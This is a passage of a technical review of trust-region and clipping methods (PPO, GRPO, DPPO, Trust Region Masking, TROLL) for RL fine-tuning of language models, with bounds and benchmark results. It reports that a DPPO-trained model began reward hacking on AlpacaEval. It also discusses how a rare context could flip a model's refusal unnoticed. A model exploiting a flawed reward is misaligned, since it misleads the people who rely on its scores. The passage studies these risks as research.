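That model is a *mixture of experts*, in which only some parts of the network, called experts, process each token. A token's probability can change abruptly when different experts process it. Zheng and colleagues found that each update changed about 10% of the experts active for the same response. GRPO did not converge properly on this model unless the training program reused the old policy's choice of experts. GSPO converged without this, because abrupt changes in single tokens' probabilities largely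 average out over a response. Other teams have the training program reuse the generating program's choice of experts, a technique called rollout router replay.

To compute the ratio, a developer can divide by the probability recorded by the generating program, or run the old policy again in the training program and divide by the recomputed probability. With recomputed probabilities, every ratio is exactly 1 at the first gradient step. Recomputing requires an extra pass through the network, which Zhang and colleagues estimate takes roughly 15% of the computation per step. It also keeps the mismatch between the two programs out of the ratio, but the training samples were still drawn using the generating program's probabilities.

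Clipping has no effect when probabilities are recomputed and each batch gets only one gradient step. Training can still collapse in this setting, even though every step uses fresh data. When Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model to reach a target number by combining given numbers, performance improved at first and then collapsed, and the policy moved far from its starting point. A small KL penalty toward the reference policy did not prevent the collapse, and the reward fell to zero around step 900.

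### A limit on probability moved

Qi and colleagues' method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), replaces PPO's test on the ratio with a test on total variation (TV) or KL divergence. DPPO removes a token's gradient if the divergence between the behavior policy and the new policy exceeds a threshold δ and the token's ratio has moved in the direction that the advantage favors. Like PPO, it always keeps the gradient for changes back toward the behavior policy.

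Comparing the full distributions at every token would take too much memory, so DPPO approximates the divergence. The *binary* version distinguishes only the sampled token from everything else, so its TV is the absolute change in that token's probability. The *top-K* version tracks the 20 most likely tokens and the sampled one, and groups the rest into a single category. Both can underestimate the true divergence but never overestimate it. In the earlier example where the robot's probability of turning right fell to 1 in 10,000, the probability of the sampled action, "left", rose from 0.50 to 0.55, so the binary TV is 0.05, while the true TV is 0.20.

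In Qi and colleagues' comparison, the simpler version did as well as the top-K version. In one run, the 20 most likely tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 training steps, so the top-K version leaves out at most a small share of it.

The table compares how strict DPPO and clipping are by giving the probability at which a token loses its gradient under each rule. It uses the binary version of DPPO and thresholds from the larger experiments.

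| Old probability and direction | PPO, 0.8 to 1.2 | DAPO, 0.8 to 1.28 | DPPO, TV limit 0.2 | DPPO, KL limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001, rising | 0.00012 | 0.00013 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.01, rising | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 0.50, rising | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.50, falling | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.99, falling | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

With a TV limit of 0.2, DPPO is never stricter than PPO with ε = 0.2. It allows the fall in a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 that motivated the method. A TV limit of 0.15, which Qi and colleagues used in their smaller experiments, would stop that fall at 0.84. The KL version also tightens the limit for very common tokens. All of these versions greatly loosen the limit on rare tokens. With a TV limit of 0.2, a token that the old policy produced once in 10,000 times can keep its gradient until the new policy produces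 it one time in five.

This is worse than PPO for a designer who worries about rare harmful actions. DPPO also shares PPO's main weakness, which is that it only removes gradients. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that removing gradients does nothing to pull back a policy that has moved too far, so they replace the cutoff with a smooth penalty.

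### What makes training collapse

Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They chose problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model could already solve, so a stable method should eventually reach 100% accuracy in training. They took four gradient steps from each batch, which held eight responses to each of 64 problems. The runs used a low-precision number format to make numerical issues easier to see.

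The first experiment tested whether a limit is needed when the learning rate is tiny, around one millionth. Two methods without a limit, CISPO and a plain policy gradient weighted by the ratio, both collapsed as the gap between the two programs' probabilities grew. CISPO, which caps the ratio, collapsed sooner than the uncapped policy gradient. DPPO kept the gap small and reached almost perfect accuracy.

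Qi and colleagues next tested which policy a method should measure distance from. A version of PPO that clipped ratios computed from the recomputed probabilities collapsed. To isolate the cause, they took the stable KL version of DPPO and changed it only to measure distance from the recomputed probabilities, and it collapsed too. In this setup, that change was as damaging as having no limit. They conclude that the limit must apply to the distance from the behavior policy.

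They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent collapse. Starting from the unstable policy gradient, they found it was enough to remove the gradient only for tokens in penalized responses whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These tokens made up at most 0.5% of the total, and the reward fluctuated more when their share rose. Raising the threshold to 0.8 led to collapse, as did measuring the fall from recomputed probabilities.

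Qi and colleagues suggest that harshly penalizing a token to which the model assigns high probability damages what the model has learned. They chose in advance to examine penalized responses, because updates on rewarded ones are usually safe. The experiment therefore shows that restraining updates on a small group of penalized tokens was sufficient for one model on one set of problems, but it does not rule out that rewarded tokens cause trouble in other settings.

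The threshold of 0.5 is also loose. A token's probability can fall from 0.99 to just above 0.49 before the threshold removes its gradient, and the threshold does not limit increases in probability. A model can evidently train stably under a rule that allows very large changes in its behavior.

Zhang and colleagues found that removing clipping from GRPO made training unstable when each batch supplied two gradient steps. Removing it from Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation, did not destabilize training within 300 steps. They attribute this to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates per sample. This explanation fits the robot results, where lower learning rates partly replaced clipping.

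Another proposed method never compares the policy with an earlier one. It drops every response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above about 0.86, because moving a token's probability p by a small amount d produces a KL divergence of at least about d²/(2p(1−p)), which becomes large when p is close to 0 or 1. A shift of 0.005 produces about 25 times as much divergence at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5.

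This filter kept training stable even with one gradient step per batch, where GRPO had collapsed. Dropping the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, as did filtering only the rewarded responses. The second result agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that penalized tokens matter. Because the filter doesn't measure distance from the old policy, its success shows that a method can stabilize training without directly limiting how far the policy changes.

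*Back to Basics* found that removing clipping slightly improved results in training from human feedback, where clipping had rarely taken effect anyway. The experiments by Qi and colleagues, which suggest that some limit is needed, trained on long reasoning responses in low precision until the unstable methods failed. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which of them makes a limit necessary.

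### Larger runs and preference training

Qi and colleagues repeated the comparison in five larger settings, using models with 8 and 30 billion parameters and about 13,000 math problems. Responses could be up to 16,000 tokens long. They tracked scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaging 32 attempts at each problem.

In all five settings, DPPO learned faster and reached better final scores than GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit. CISPO collapsed completely on the 30-billion-parameter base model, and GRPO collapsed on a version of that model already trained to reason at length. On the base model, DPPO outperformed the other methods even when they used rollout router replay and it did not.

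The results also changed little when Qi and colleagues varied DPPO's TV threshold between 0.10 and 0.20. A designer who wanted smaller updates for safety could apparently lower the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 without losing much math performance. Qi and colleagues did not test thresholds small enough to constrain rare tokens as tightly as PPO does.

A program can check the answer to a math problem, but in preference training the reward comes from a second model that has learned to predict which responses people prefer. Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO in preference training of Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. DPPO raised the reward faster and further on both models.

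Qi and colleagues also scored a version of the Qwen model on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. After 150 training steps, its length-adjusted win rate was 80.9% with DPPO and 77.1% with GRPO, up from 59.4% before training. DPPO's reward rose from 51 to 70 between steps 150 and 450, but they report that later versions did worse on AlpacaEval, and they call this reward hacking.

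The AlpacaEval result is the most relevant one here for safety, because limiting each update kept training stable but did not prevent the model from learning to exploit the reward. DPPO is attractive because it raises the reward quickly, but when the reward is flawed, the model can also start exploiting it sooner.

### Comparisons by other teams

Two later studies compared DPPO with competing methods. Cai and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math and code. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained four models on math in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. One of Mao's coauthors also worked on DPPO, so the study by Cai and colleagues is the more independent test.

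| Average score | GRPO | CISPO | DPPO | Study's own best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, math | 27.7 | 30.5 | 39.0 | 41.5 |
| Cai and colleagues, code | 52.4 | 51.3 | 53.8 | 59.7 |
| Mao and colleagues, 1.7B | 27.9 | 28.8 | 28.2 | 31.9 |
| Mao and colleagues, 1.7B base | 8.9 | 11.9 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| Mao and colleagues, 8B base | 24.0 | 29.6 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| Mao and colleagues, 30B base | 38.2 | collapsed | 49.2 | 54.8 |

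DPPO beat GRPO in every row, so its advantage over ratio clipping has held up, but the margin ranges from 0.3 points on the smallest reasoning model to about 11 points in two other settings. Cai and colleagues also tested DAPO's uneven clipping range. It scored 34.6 on math, so widening the range alone produced about three-fifths of DPPO's gain on that task. On code, DAPO scored 54.3, slightly ahead of DPPO.

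CISPO provides mixed evidence for the view that language models need a limit. In Mao and colleagues' study, it scored slightly higher than DPPO on the three smaller models but collapsed on the largest, and Qi and colleagues saw the same failure on the same base model. Tests on small models alone would have given little warning of this failure.

The methods in both studies also outperform DPPO by changing its limit. Cai and colleagues' best rule measures each token's contribution to KL divergence, weighted by the token's old probability, which again lets the probabilities of rare tokens change more. Mao and colleagues object that DPPO applies the same threshold to every token, even though a change to an early token affects all the tokens after it. Their method is stricter with early tokens and with responses that have already drifted.

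These studies count correct answers and watch for collapse, so a looser limit looks better whenever it lets the model learn more. As with the robots, the scores do not measure how much behavior changes. To find out whether DPPO or GRPO changes behavior more gradually, researchers would have to take models that have reached the same score and compare their behavior on prompts unrelated to their training.

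## How small changes per token add up over a long response

A language model writes a response one token at a time, so small changes in its token probabilities can add up to a large change in which responses it writes. Suppose the total variation (TV) between the old and new policies is at most 0.005 in every *context*, meaning the prompt plus the text so far. One can then sample from the two policies jointly so that, as long as their texts agree, they choose the same next token at least 99.5% of the time. This guarantees only a 0.995^4096 chance, about one in a billion, that they agree on all 4,096 tokens of a long response.

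The two policies' distributions over whole responses overlap by at least this chance, so the TV distance between them is at most one minus this chance. Mao and colleagues prove the same product bound for the part of a response that follows any given token.

| Largest TV at any token | Guaranteed overlap, 100 tokens | Guaranteed overlap, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 in 10 billion | practically zero |
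| 0.005 | 61% | about 1 in a billion |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 66% |
| 0.0000025 | 99.98% | 99% |

The first row uses the higher of DPPO's thresholds and assumes that a program strictly enforced it. Even the 66% in the third row is a weak guarantee on the caution reading, because 34% of the new policy's responses could be of a kind that the old policy never gave.

These figures are worst cases, and how close a policy comes to them depends on which words gain probability. If the new policy moves 0.005 of probability at every token onto a word the old policy never used, that word appears about 20 times on average in a 4,096-token response. Nearly every response contains it, so the overlap is one in a billion, as in the worst case. If every token is instead a choice between two words, which the old policy makes at 50/50 and the new policy at 50.5/49.5, the favored word appears about 20 more times on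 average. But its count already has a standard deviation of about 32 across responses, so the overlap is about 75%.

The TV per token is 0.005 in both cases, but the KL divergence is 0.005 nats per token in the first case and 0.00005 in the second. Bounds that use KL divergence can therefore be much tighter over a long response.

### Why the classical error bound grows with the square of length

The same accumulation affects the surrogate objective, which evaluates the new policy's choices in contexts that the old policy reached. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) bound the resulting error when a response of T tokens receives a single reward between 0 and 1. Because there is no discounting, T replaces 1/(1−γ) in the earlier improvement bound.

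Let D be the largest TV in any context. At position t, the error is at most twice the product of two quantities. One is the average advantage of the new policy's choices in a single context, which can't exceed 2D. The other is how far the distribution of contexts has shifted by then, which is at most (t−1)D because each earlier token can add D. Position t therefore contributes up to 4D²(t−1), and adding up all the positions gives

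error ≤ 2T(T−1)D² ≤ T(T−1)δ,

where δ is the largest KL divergence in any context and the second step uses Pinsker's inequality. With T = 4,096 and δ = 0.0001, the bound is 1,677. The true returns of two policies can never differ by more than 1, so this bound says nothing useful about whether an update helped.

Early tokens contribute most to this error. In Mao and colleagues' version of the bound, the weight on a token's change is proportional to the number of tokens that follow it, so the first of 4,096 tokens counts 4,095 times as much as the second-to-last. In their experiments, setting tighter limits on early tokens than on late ones led to higher scores than randomly reassigning the same limits across positions.

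If the goal is caution, however, late tokens matter as much as early ones. The overlap is a product that weights every position equally, and the last few tokens of a response may be the ones that send a message or delete a file. Mao and colleagues' rule allows 25% more divergence at the end of a response than at the start, which is reasonable for accuracy but not justified as a way to limit harm.

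### How to tighten the bound

Li and colleagues improve the classical bound mostly by estimating the shift in contexts more carefully. The classical estimate, (t−1)D, grows without limit and passes 1 after about 200 tokens when D = 0.005, but a total variation (TV) distance can't exceed 1. Capping the estimate at 1 gives what they call the coupling bound.

A second method adds up KL divergence instead of TV. The KL divergence between the two distributions of contexts at position t is at most (t−1)δ, and by Pinsker's inequality the TV is at most the square root of half of that. The shift then grows with the square root of the position, and the total error with T^1.5:

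error ≤ (4/3) × T^1.5 × δ.

This is the "Pinsker-marginal" bound, in the form that holds when δ is at most 2/T. The "mixed" bound limits the shift at every position by the divergence between whole responses, which helps if the policies differ at only a few tokens. The "adaptive" bound uses the average total variation (TV) distance at each position instead of the largest TV distance anywhere.

Li and colleagues compare the bounds for 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, assuming a KL divergence of 0.01 over the whole response. For the last column, they also assume a largest TV of 0.005 per token and a TV of 0.05 between whole responses, both slightly smaller than Pinsker's inequality would give.

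| Bound | Growth with length | Error, from KL alone | Error, with TV also known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Coupling | T, once the cap applies | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker-marginal | T^1.5 | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Mixed | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Adaptive | depends on the data | at most 35.0 | at most 24.7 |

The paper describes the drop from 1,677 to 4.1 as a 409-fold improvement, but the two figures come from different columns. Within the last column, the improvement is about 205-fold. The best figures also depend on the assumption that the policies rarely differ. If every token had a KL divergence of 0.0001, the total would be 0.41 instead of 0.01. The mixed bound from KL alone would then rise to about 52, and the Pinsker-marginal bound of 35 would be the best available.

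Even 4.1 is more than four times the maximum reward. An improvement is guaranteed only if the surrogate predicts a gain above 4.1, which would already be badly wrong. The table's assumptions imply a stronger guarantee than any of its rows. If the TV between whole responses is 0.05 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the return can't change by more than 0.05 in either direction.

The paper calls its guarantees "non-vacuous", and its formulas give errors below 1 if the changes are small enough or the responses short enough. By the Pinsker-marginal formula, a response of 4,096 tokens needs a δ below about 0.0000029. At δ = 0.0001, the response has to be shorter than about 380 tokens. If the policies differ as sparsely as in the table, the mixed bound from KL alone allows a δ of up to about 0.000012 at 4,096 tokens. Li and colleagues train with a far higher threshold of 0.05 for the largest KL divergence.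 At that threshold, the Pinsker-marginal bound for 4,096 tokens, with its caps, is about 2,600.

### An average cannot certify the worst case

All of Li and colleagues' bounds contain the largest divergence in any context, which is hard to measure because nobody can visit every context. It can't be reliably inferred from an average over sampled responses either. They prove in Proposition 3.10 that no function of the average KL divergence, summed over a response, gives an upper limit on the largest KL divergence that holds for every pair of policies.

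One example is enough for the proof. Suppose the KL divergence between the policies is 1 in a context that occurs with probability p, and the policies are identical in all other contexts. The largest divergence is 1 for any p, but the average is p, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose one response in a million reaches a context where the user asks for help with a particular crime. The old policy refuses with probability 0.99 and the new one with probability 0.01. The KL divergence in that context is about 4.5 nats and the TV is 0.98, so the behavior has almost completely reversed. But this adds only 0.0000045 nats to the average KL divergence, which is too little for a training program to detect.

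A low average KL divergence limits how far behavior can change in common contexts. If the total KL divergence over a response averages 0.01 nats, a context that comes up in 10% of responses can't have a KL divergence above 0.1 nats. This limit rises in inverse proportion to how often the context comes up.

The proposition doesn't quite support Li and colleagues' conclusion that controlling the average is not enough for training. Qi and colleagues prove a bound on the surrogate's error that uses only an average. Its penalty is four times the maximum reward times the expected sum of the TVs along a response. *Stale but Stable* (2026) uses the same bound and notes that the penalty still grows with length because it adds up the TVs instead of averaging them per token. At a TV of 0.005 for each of 4,096 tokens, the penalty is about 82 times the maximum reward. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026),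 in *FlashREINFORCE*, also bound the error by expected divergence alone, but their bound is much looser at these settings.

In Qi and colleagues' bound, the reversed refusal adds only about 0.000004 to the penalty when the maximum reward is 1. That weight is right for training, because a context that appears once in a million responses can hardly affect the average reward, and slowing down every update to protect it would be wasteful. But a single response in that context may do serious harm, and the context may not be as rare in use as it is in training, since a user who wants the harmful answer can create it on purpose.

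### Masking whole responses

Li and colleagues propose Trust Region Masking (TRM), which excludes a whole response from an update if the policies differ too much at any of its tokens. They argue that handling tokens separately fails in two ways. First, PPO keeps the full gradient of a penalized token whose ratio is large, even if the ratio is large only because the generating and training programs assign it different probabilities. In a mixture-of-experts model, this mismatch can produce a ratio of about 900, which multiplies the gradient by the same factor. Second, removing only that token from the loss isn't enough, because the tokens after it remain in the loss and follow text that the training policy might never have produced.

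The algorithm has the following steps:

1. The generating program produces a batch of responses and stores its probabilities for the full vocabulary at every token.
2. The training program computes its own probabilities for the same texts.
3. For each token, TRM calculates the KL divergence between the two distributions.
4. If the largest divergence in a response exceeds δ, the response gets a weight of 0. Otherwise it gets a weight of 1.
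5. The program adds up the gradients of the accepted responses and divides by the size of the whole batch, so that rejections make the step smaller.
6. The optimizer updates the parameters.

A second version tests the average divergence over the response instead of the largest, and a third applies both tests. If storing the full distributions takes too much memory, a program can estimate the divergence from the sampled tokens' ratios, but then the paper's theorem does not apply.

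Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on math problems and scored it on the 2025 AIME. They used different programs to generate the responses and compute the gradients, and measured the gap between the programs by comparing the average log-probability per token that each gave to the same response. The gap was larger and the score was worse with ratio clipping than with token-level weighting without clipping. TRM kept the gap small and the score rising, both with a limit of 0.05 on the largest divergence and with a limit of 0.001 on the average.

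With looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002, training failed with either test alone but succeeded with both. Li and colleagues attribute this to the first test catching outliers and the second limiting accumulated drift. The result could also mean that training simply needed a stricter filter, since the two tests together reject every response that either one would reject.

Mao and colleagues compared TRM with other methods on four models, using the settings from the original paper. On the two smaller base models, both versions of TRM beat GRPO, and on the smallest reasoning model both did slightly worse. On the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters, the version that tests the average divergence scored 49.0, close to DPPO's 49.2, while the version that tests the largest divergence scored 20.3, far below GRPO's 38.2.

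Response length may explain part of this failure. The 30-billion-parameter model could write up to 16,000 tokens, twice as many as the others, and a longer response has more chances to fail the test. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, a response of 8,000 tokens passes 45% of the time and one of 16,000 tokens passes 20% of the time. The model then learns mostly from its shorter answers. This model is also a mixture of experts, where abrupt changes at single tokens are common. Li and colleagues recognize the length problem and suggest tests that average over the response, but these tests don't directly limit the largest change.

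Hu and colleagues' experiments at NVIDIA give stronger evidence for judging whole responses. They applied the same divergence measure and threshold of 0.001 either to a response's average or to each token separately. Training remained stable for 2,160 steps when the threshold applied to the average, but collapsed by step 1,237 when it applied to each token, and the score on a set of competition problems fell from 51.9 to 26.3.

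### What masking leaves unchanged

TRM may not limit how far the policy moves, even if training is stable. Li and colleagues themselves object that masking tokens changes the loss but leaves the two policies, and therefore the divergence between them, unchanged. The same is true of masking whole responses. If the new policy has already become likely to give a dangerous answer, dropping that answer from the loss does not make it less likely.

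The paper's main theorem gives an error bound only if the divergence is at most δ in every reachable context. If that condition holds, the mask removes no responses. If it fails, the bound does not apply, however many responses the mask removes. Li and colleagues acknowledge both points and conclude that masking has two uses, testing the condition and keeping unreliable responses out of the gradient. The statement in the paper's conclusion that masking "enforces" the constraint is therefore too strong.

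They also derive a guarantee that doesn't need the condition. It subtracts three amounts from the predicted gain: the share of rejected responses, the TV between whole responses, and a bound on the error among accepted responses. Accepting only responses in which every token's ratio is close to 1 gives such a bound, but the bound grows exponentially with response length. If every ratio is within about 1% of 1, the exponential factor can reach e^41 over 4,096 tokens.

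TRM measures the divergence only before the gradient step. If the generating and training policies agree exactly at the start, every response passes, and TRM doesn't limit the size of the step that follows. PPO's clipping doesn't limit the size of its first gradient step either.

Rejected responses can also keep changing, because they share parameters with accepted ones. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) notes the same limitation for single-token masks.

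Hu and colleagues measured how much their filter reduced the divergence from the behavior policy. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on responses that were about four updates old, with and without the filter:

| Updates | Divergence with filter | Divergence without filter | AIME score with filter | AIME score without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,801–5,000 | 0.000673 | 0.000738 | 32.2 | 30.6 |
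| 5,801–6,000 | 0.000896 | 0.000945 | 33.7 | 30.6 |

The filter improved the scores but reduced the average divergence by only 9% in the first period and 5% in the second. Even with the filter on, the divergence rose between the two periods. Their measure uses only the sampled token's probability, so, as they note, passing the test does not limit the full divergence.

The condition covers every reachable context, but TRM checks only those in the sampled responses. With exact divergences, a single rejected response disproves the condition, although Li and colleagues recommend monitoring whether at least 70% of responses pass, as a sign that it holds. Even a perfect pass rate is weak evidence for it. If all 512 responses in a batch pass, one can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.6% of responses would fail. The context in which the model stopped refusing, which occurs in one response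 in a million, would appear in about one of every 2,000 such batches.

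## Methods that enforce the limit more strictly

Clipping, DPPO and response masking all drop samples from the gradient, so they don't correct a policy that has already moved too far. Stricter methods stop the update early, pull the policy back, reject a step, or project the policy onto the trust region.

### Stopping the update early

The example program on OpenAI's teaching page combines clipping with a stopping rule. It measures the mean KL divergence between the old and new policies during the update and stops taking gradient steps once the divergence passes a threshold. By default, the threshold is 0.01 nats and the program takes at most 80 gradient steps on a batch of 4,000 time steps.

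At the delivery robot's junction, gradient steps of size 0.1 bring the KL divergence to 0.003 and then 0.011, so the rule ends the update just past the threshold. With a step size of 1, the first step brings the divergence to 0.25, 25 times the threshold. The rule prevents a second step but keeps the result of the first, so the learning rate still determines how far the policy can overshoot.

Sun and colleagues' Early Stopping Policy Optimization (ESPO) maximizes the surrogate objective without clipping. After each pass over the data, it computes the average distance of the sampled ratios from 1 and ends the update if this average exceeds 0.25, which corresponds to an average total variation (TV) of about 0.125. One pass can contain many gradient steps, so the policy can overshoot the threshold by more than it could with a check after every step.

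ESPO's theoretical support is a new bound:

new return − old return ≥ 1/(1−γ) × [ average of r × A − ξγ/(1−γ) × average of |r − 1| ].

The old policy's advantages average zero, so the average of r × A cannot exceed the average of |r − 1| times ξ, the largest absolute advantage. For any γ above 0.5, the penalty is therefore larger than the largest possible gain, and the bound cannot guarantee an improvement. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make steps too small, so they chose the threshold of 0.25 by experiment.

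In those experiments, ESPO clearly outperformed PPO and TRPO on Ant, Humanoid, HumanoidStandup and Walker2d. Adding a KL stopping rule to clipped PPO also raised its reward substantially on several robots. ESPO's stopping rule and the KL rule both kept the ratios in a much narrower range than clipping alone.

Sun and colleagues also compared stopping at an average ratio distance of 0.25 with stopping at a mean KL divergence of 0.05. If an update shifted a robot's bell curve of actions equally in every state, the two rules would stop at almost the same point. In practice, the average ratio distance was much smaller under the KL rule. This suggests that a few large changes accounted for most of the KL divergence, while the ratio rule let the policy change more evenly.

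When several computers train the same policy, ESPO stops the update only after the smallest of their averages passes the threshold. One computer whose data show little change can therefore prolong the update for all of them. Sun and colleagues chose this version because it gave better results.

### Pulling the policy back

Wang and colleagues change the objective so that moving too far reduces it. In PPO with *rollback*, a good action whose ratio r has passed 1+ε contributes

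[ (1+α)(1+ε) − αr ] × A

instead of the constant (1+ε) × A. The objective now falls as r rises, at α times the rate at which it rose inside the clip range. A mirror-image rule applies to bad actions whose ratios fall below 1−ε.

The result depends heavily on the strength α. In the earlier example with the lobby, the lift and the ward, ordinary clipping let the ward action's ratio reach 6.2 because the other two samples kept pushing the shared parameter. Suppose all three samples have equal advantages and the steps are tiny. With α = 0.3, which Wang and colleagues used for most robots, the ward sample's pull outweighs the push from the other two, and the ward ratio stays at about 1.2. With α = 0.02, their setting for Humanoid, it still reaches about 5.7.

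As α goes to infinity, the policy that maximizes the rollback objective provably keeps every ratio within the clip range. The proof doesn't cover the finite values of α used in training or an optimizer that stops before reaching the maximum. In the robot experiments, rollback greatly reduced the share of ratios outside the range but did not eliminate them.

*Truly PPO* applies the same idea to KL divergence. Each sample contributes r × A, as in the plain surrogate. If the KL divergence in the sample's state is at least δ and the ratio has not moved against the advantage, the objective subtracts α times that divergence. For most robots, δ was 0.03 and α was 5.

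The advantage still pushes the policy outward once it is outside the trust region, so the policy settles where this push balances the pull back. At the junction, this happens at a KL divergence of about 0.07, more than twice δ. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation first weakens the push, and the policy stays near 0.03. How well the limit holds therefore depends on the scale of the advantages.

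Wang and colleagues also prove that a version of Truly PPO never lowers the return, but this version uses the largest KL divergence over all states and sets α to 4ξγ/(1−γ)², where ξ is the largest advantage. At γ = 0.99, α is 39,600 times the largest advantage, whereas they used α = 5 in training.

Late in training, Truly PPO averaged a reward of 4,085 on Walker2d and 3,264 on Hopper, compared with 3,276 and 2,849 for PPO. It did slightly worse than PPO on Swimmer. Its largest KL divergences were smaller than PPO's, but on some tasks they were slightly larger than those of a simpler variant, which removes the gradient outside the trust region but doesn't push the policy back toward it.

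### Rejecting a step

TRPO checks each new policy against a KL limit before accepting it. It first uses second-order information to choose a direction and a step length that should just satisfy the limit. Because this calculation is approximate, the actual KL divergence may exceed the limit, so TRPO then runs a *backtracking line search*. It starts with the full step and shortens it until the surrogate objective improves and the mean KL divergence is within the limit. If no attempted step meets both conditions, TRPO keeps the old policy.

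Suppose a line search with a KL divergence limit of 0.01 started from the junction's large step and halved it until the divergence was within the limit. The divergence would be 0.25 for the full step, then 0.07, 0.018 and 0.005. The search would accept the last step, an eighth of the original, whereas early stopping would have kept the full step.

*Differentiable Trust Region Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Otto, Becker and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a hard constraint, but it limits only the average change over the batch, so behavior can still change a lot in a few states.

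### Projecting the policy onto the trust region

Otto and colleagues set a separate limit, or trust region, for each state. Their method adds a final layer to a robot's policy network. The network outputs the center and spread of a bell curve for the motor commands. If these values fall outside the trust region, the layer replaces them with the nearest values inside it.

The layer sets the new center to a weighted average of the old and proposed centers. Suppose the old center is 0, the proposed center is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1. If the limit on the squared distance is 0.04, the layer moves the center back to 0.2. With the spread unchanged, the KL divergence is 0.02 and the TV is 0.08. Otto and colleagues also built versions that measure the change in spread by KL divergence, by the Wasserstein distance (based on how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one curve into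 the other) or by the Frobenius norm of the difference between the covariance matrices. The projection layers performed as well as or better than existing methods and depended less on implementation details.

The layer needs the old policy's output to locate the trust region. Keeping the layer permanently would require each policy to run the one before it, so a robot would need 101 networks after 100 updates. Otto and colleagues avoid this by adding a penalty that trains the network's own output to match the projected output. The limit on the network itself is then approximate again. They also note that training can enforce the constraint only in states that the policy visited while collecting data.

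Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, extended projection to language models. At each token, TROLL looks for the distribution closest to the model's new output whose KL divergence from the old policy is at most ε. The solution has the form

projected probability ∝ (old probability)^(η/(1+η)) × (new probability)^(1/(1+η)).

A larger η keeps the result closer to the old policy, so a one-dimensional search can find the smallest η that satisfies the limit. At the junction, the large step produced probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. With a limit of 0.02, η is about 2.7, and the projection changes these probabilities to 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14.

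TROLL computes the ratios in the surrogate objective from the projected probabilities. Gradients can pass through the projection, so a token outside the trust region still affects the update, whereas clipping would drop it. But the finished model writes text without the projection, and Becker and colleagues point out that its unprojected output may still be arbitrarily far from the old policy. As in the robot version, a penalty pulls that output toward the projection.

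Like clipping, the projection has no effect on the first gradient step of an update, and no later step can correct the last one.

TROLL scored roughly 3 to 10 percentage points higher than clipping on math and 7 to 18 points higher on code. It also trained some models stably when clipping failed completely.

### Penalties and variable ranges from 2026

*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaces clipping with a penalty on the average of (r − 1)² over the sampled tokens. When the old and new policies are close, this average is about twice the KL divergence between them. The method can adjust the penalty's strength λ to keep the average near a target, or fix λ at 0.04.

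The fixed setting constrains individual tokens very weakly. The gradient of a token's term is proportional to A − 2λ(r − 1), so when the advantage A is +1, the gradient changes sign only once the ratio r exceeds 13.5. When A is −1, it never changes sign, because r cannot fall below zero.

The method's best result came from reusing old data. With the method, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 34.2 on five math benchmarks when trained on responses stored from the last four rounds and 29.5 when trained only on fresh responses, compared with 29.2 for GRPO. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the method's better version scored 57.55, and GRPO with a raised upper clip limit scored 57.50. These results are evidence that the method uses data efficiently, but not that it keeps behavior closer to the old policy.

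BandPO, by Li and colleagues, keeps clipping but computes the range for each token from its old probability p and a radius δ. In the version that uses KL divergence, the range ends at the two values of the new probability q that satisfy

p × ln(p/q) + (1−p) × ln((1−p)/(1−q)) = δ.

BandPO uses the same boundary as DPPO's binary KL version, but measures divergence from the old policy instead of the behavior policy. Its range is the widest that the trust region allows for a single token's probability, so a token can be within range while changes to other tokens put the whole distribution outside the trust region.

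A 3-billion-parameter model trained with BandPO averaged 22.0 on three math competitions, compared with 17.6 for GRPO and 20.5 for GRPO with a raised upper limit. BandPO clipped about as many tokens as GRPO, but almost never stopped a rare token from becoming more likely. Entropy settled at about 0.2 instead of 0.02, so the model kept spreading probability over more alternatives. Letting rare tokens become more likely helps learning, but it also removes a restraint on harmful ones.

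Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), by Yao and colleagues, replaces DPPO's cutoff with a smooth penalty. When a token's probability has moved by d in the direction its advantage favors, DRPO multiplies its gradient by 1 − d/δ. If δ = 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage started at probability 0.50, this weight is 0.5 at 0.60, zero at 0.70, and negative at 0.80, where the gradient pushes the probability back down. If the probability has moved by d against the advantage, the weight is 1 + d/δ, which speeds up the correction.

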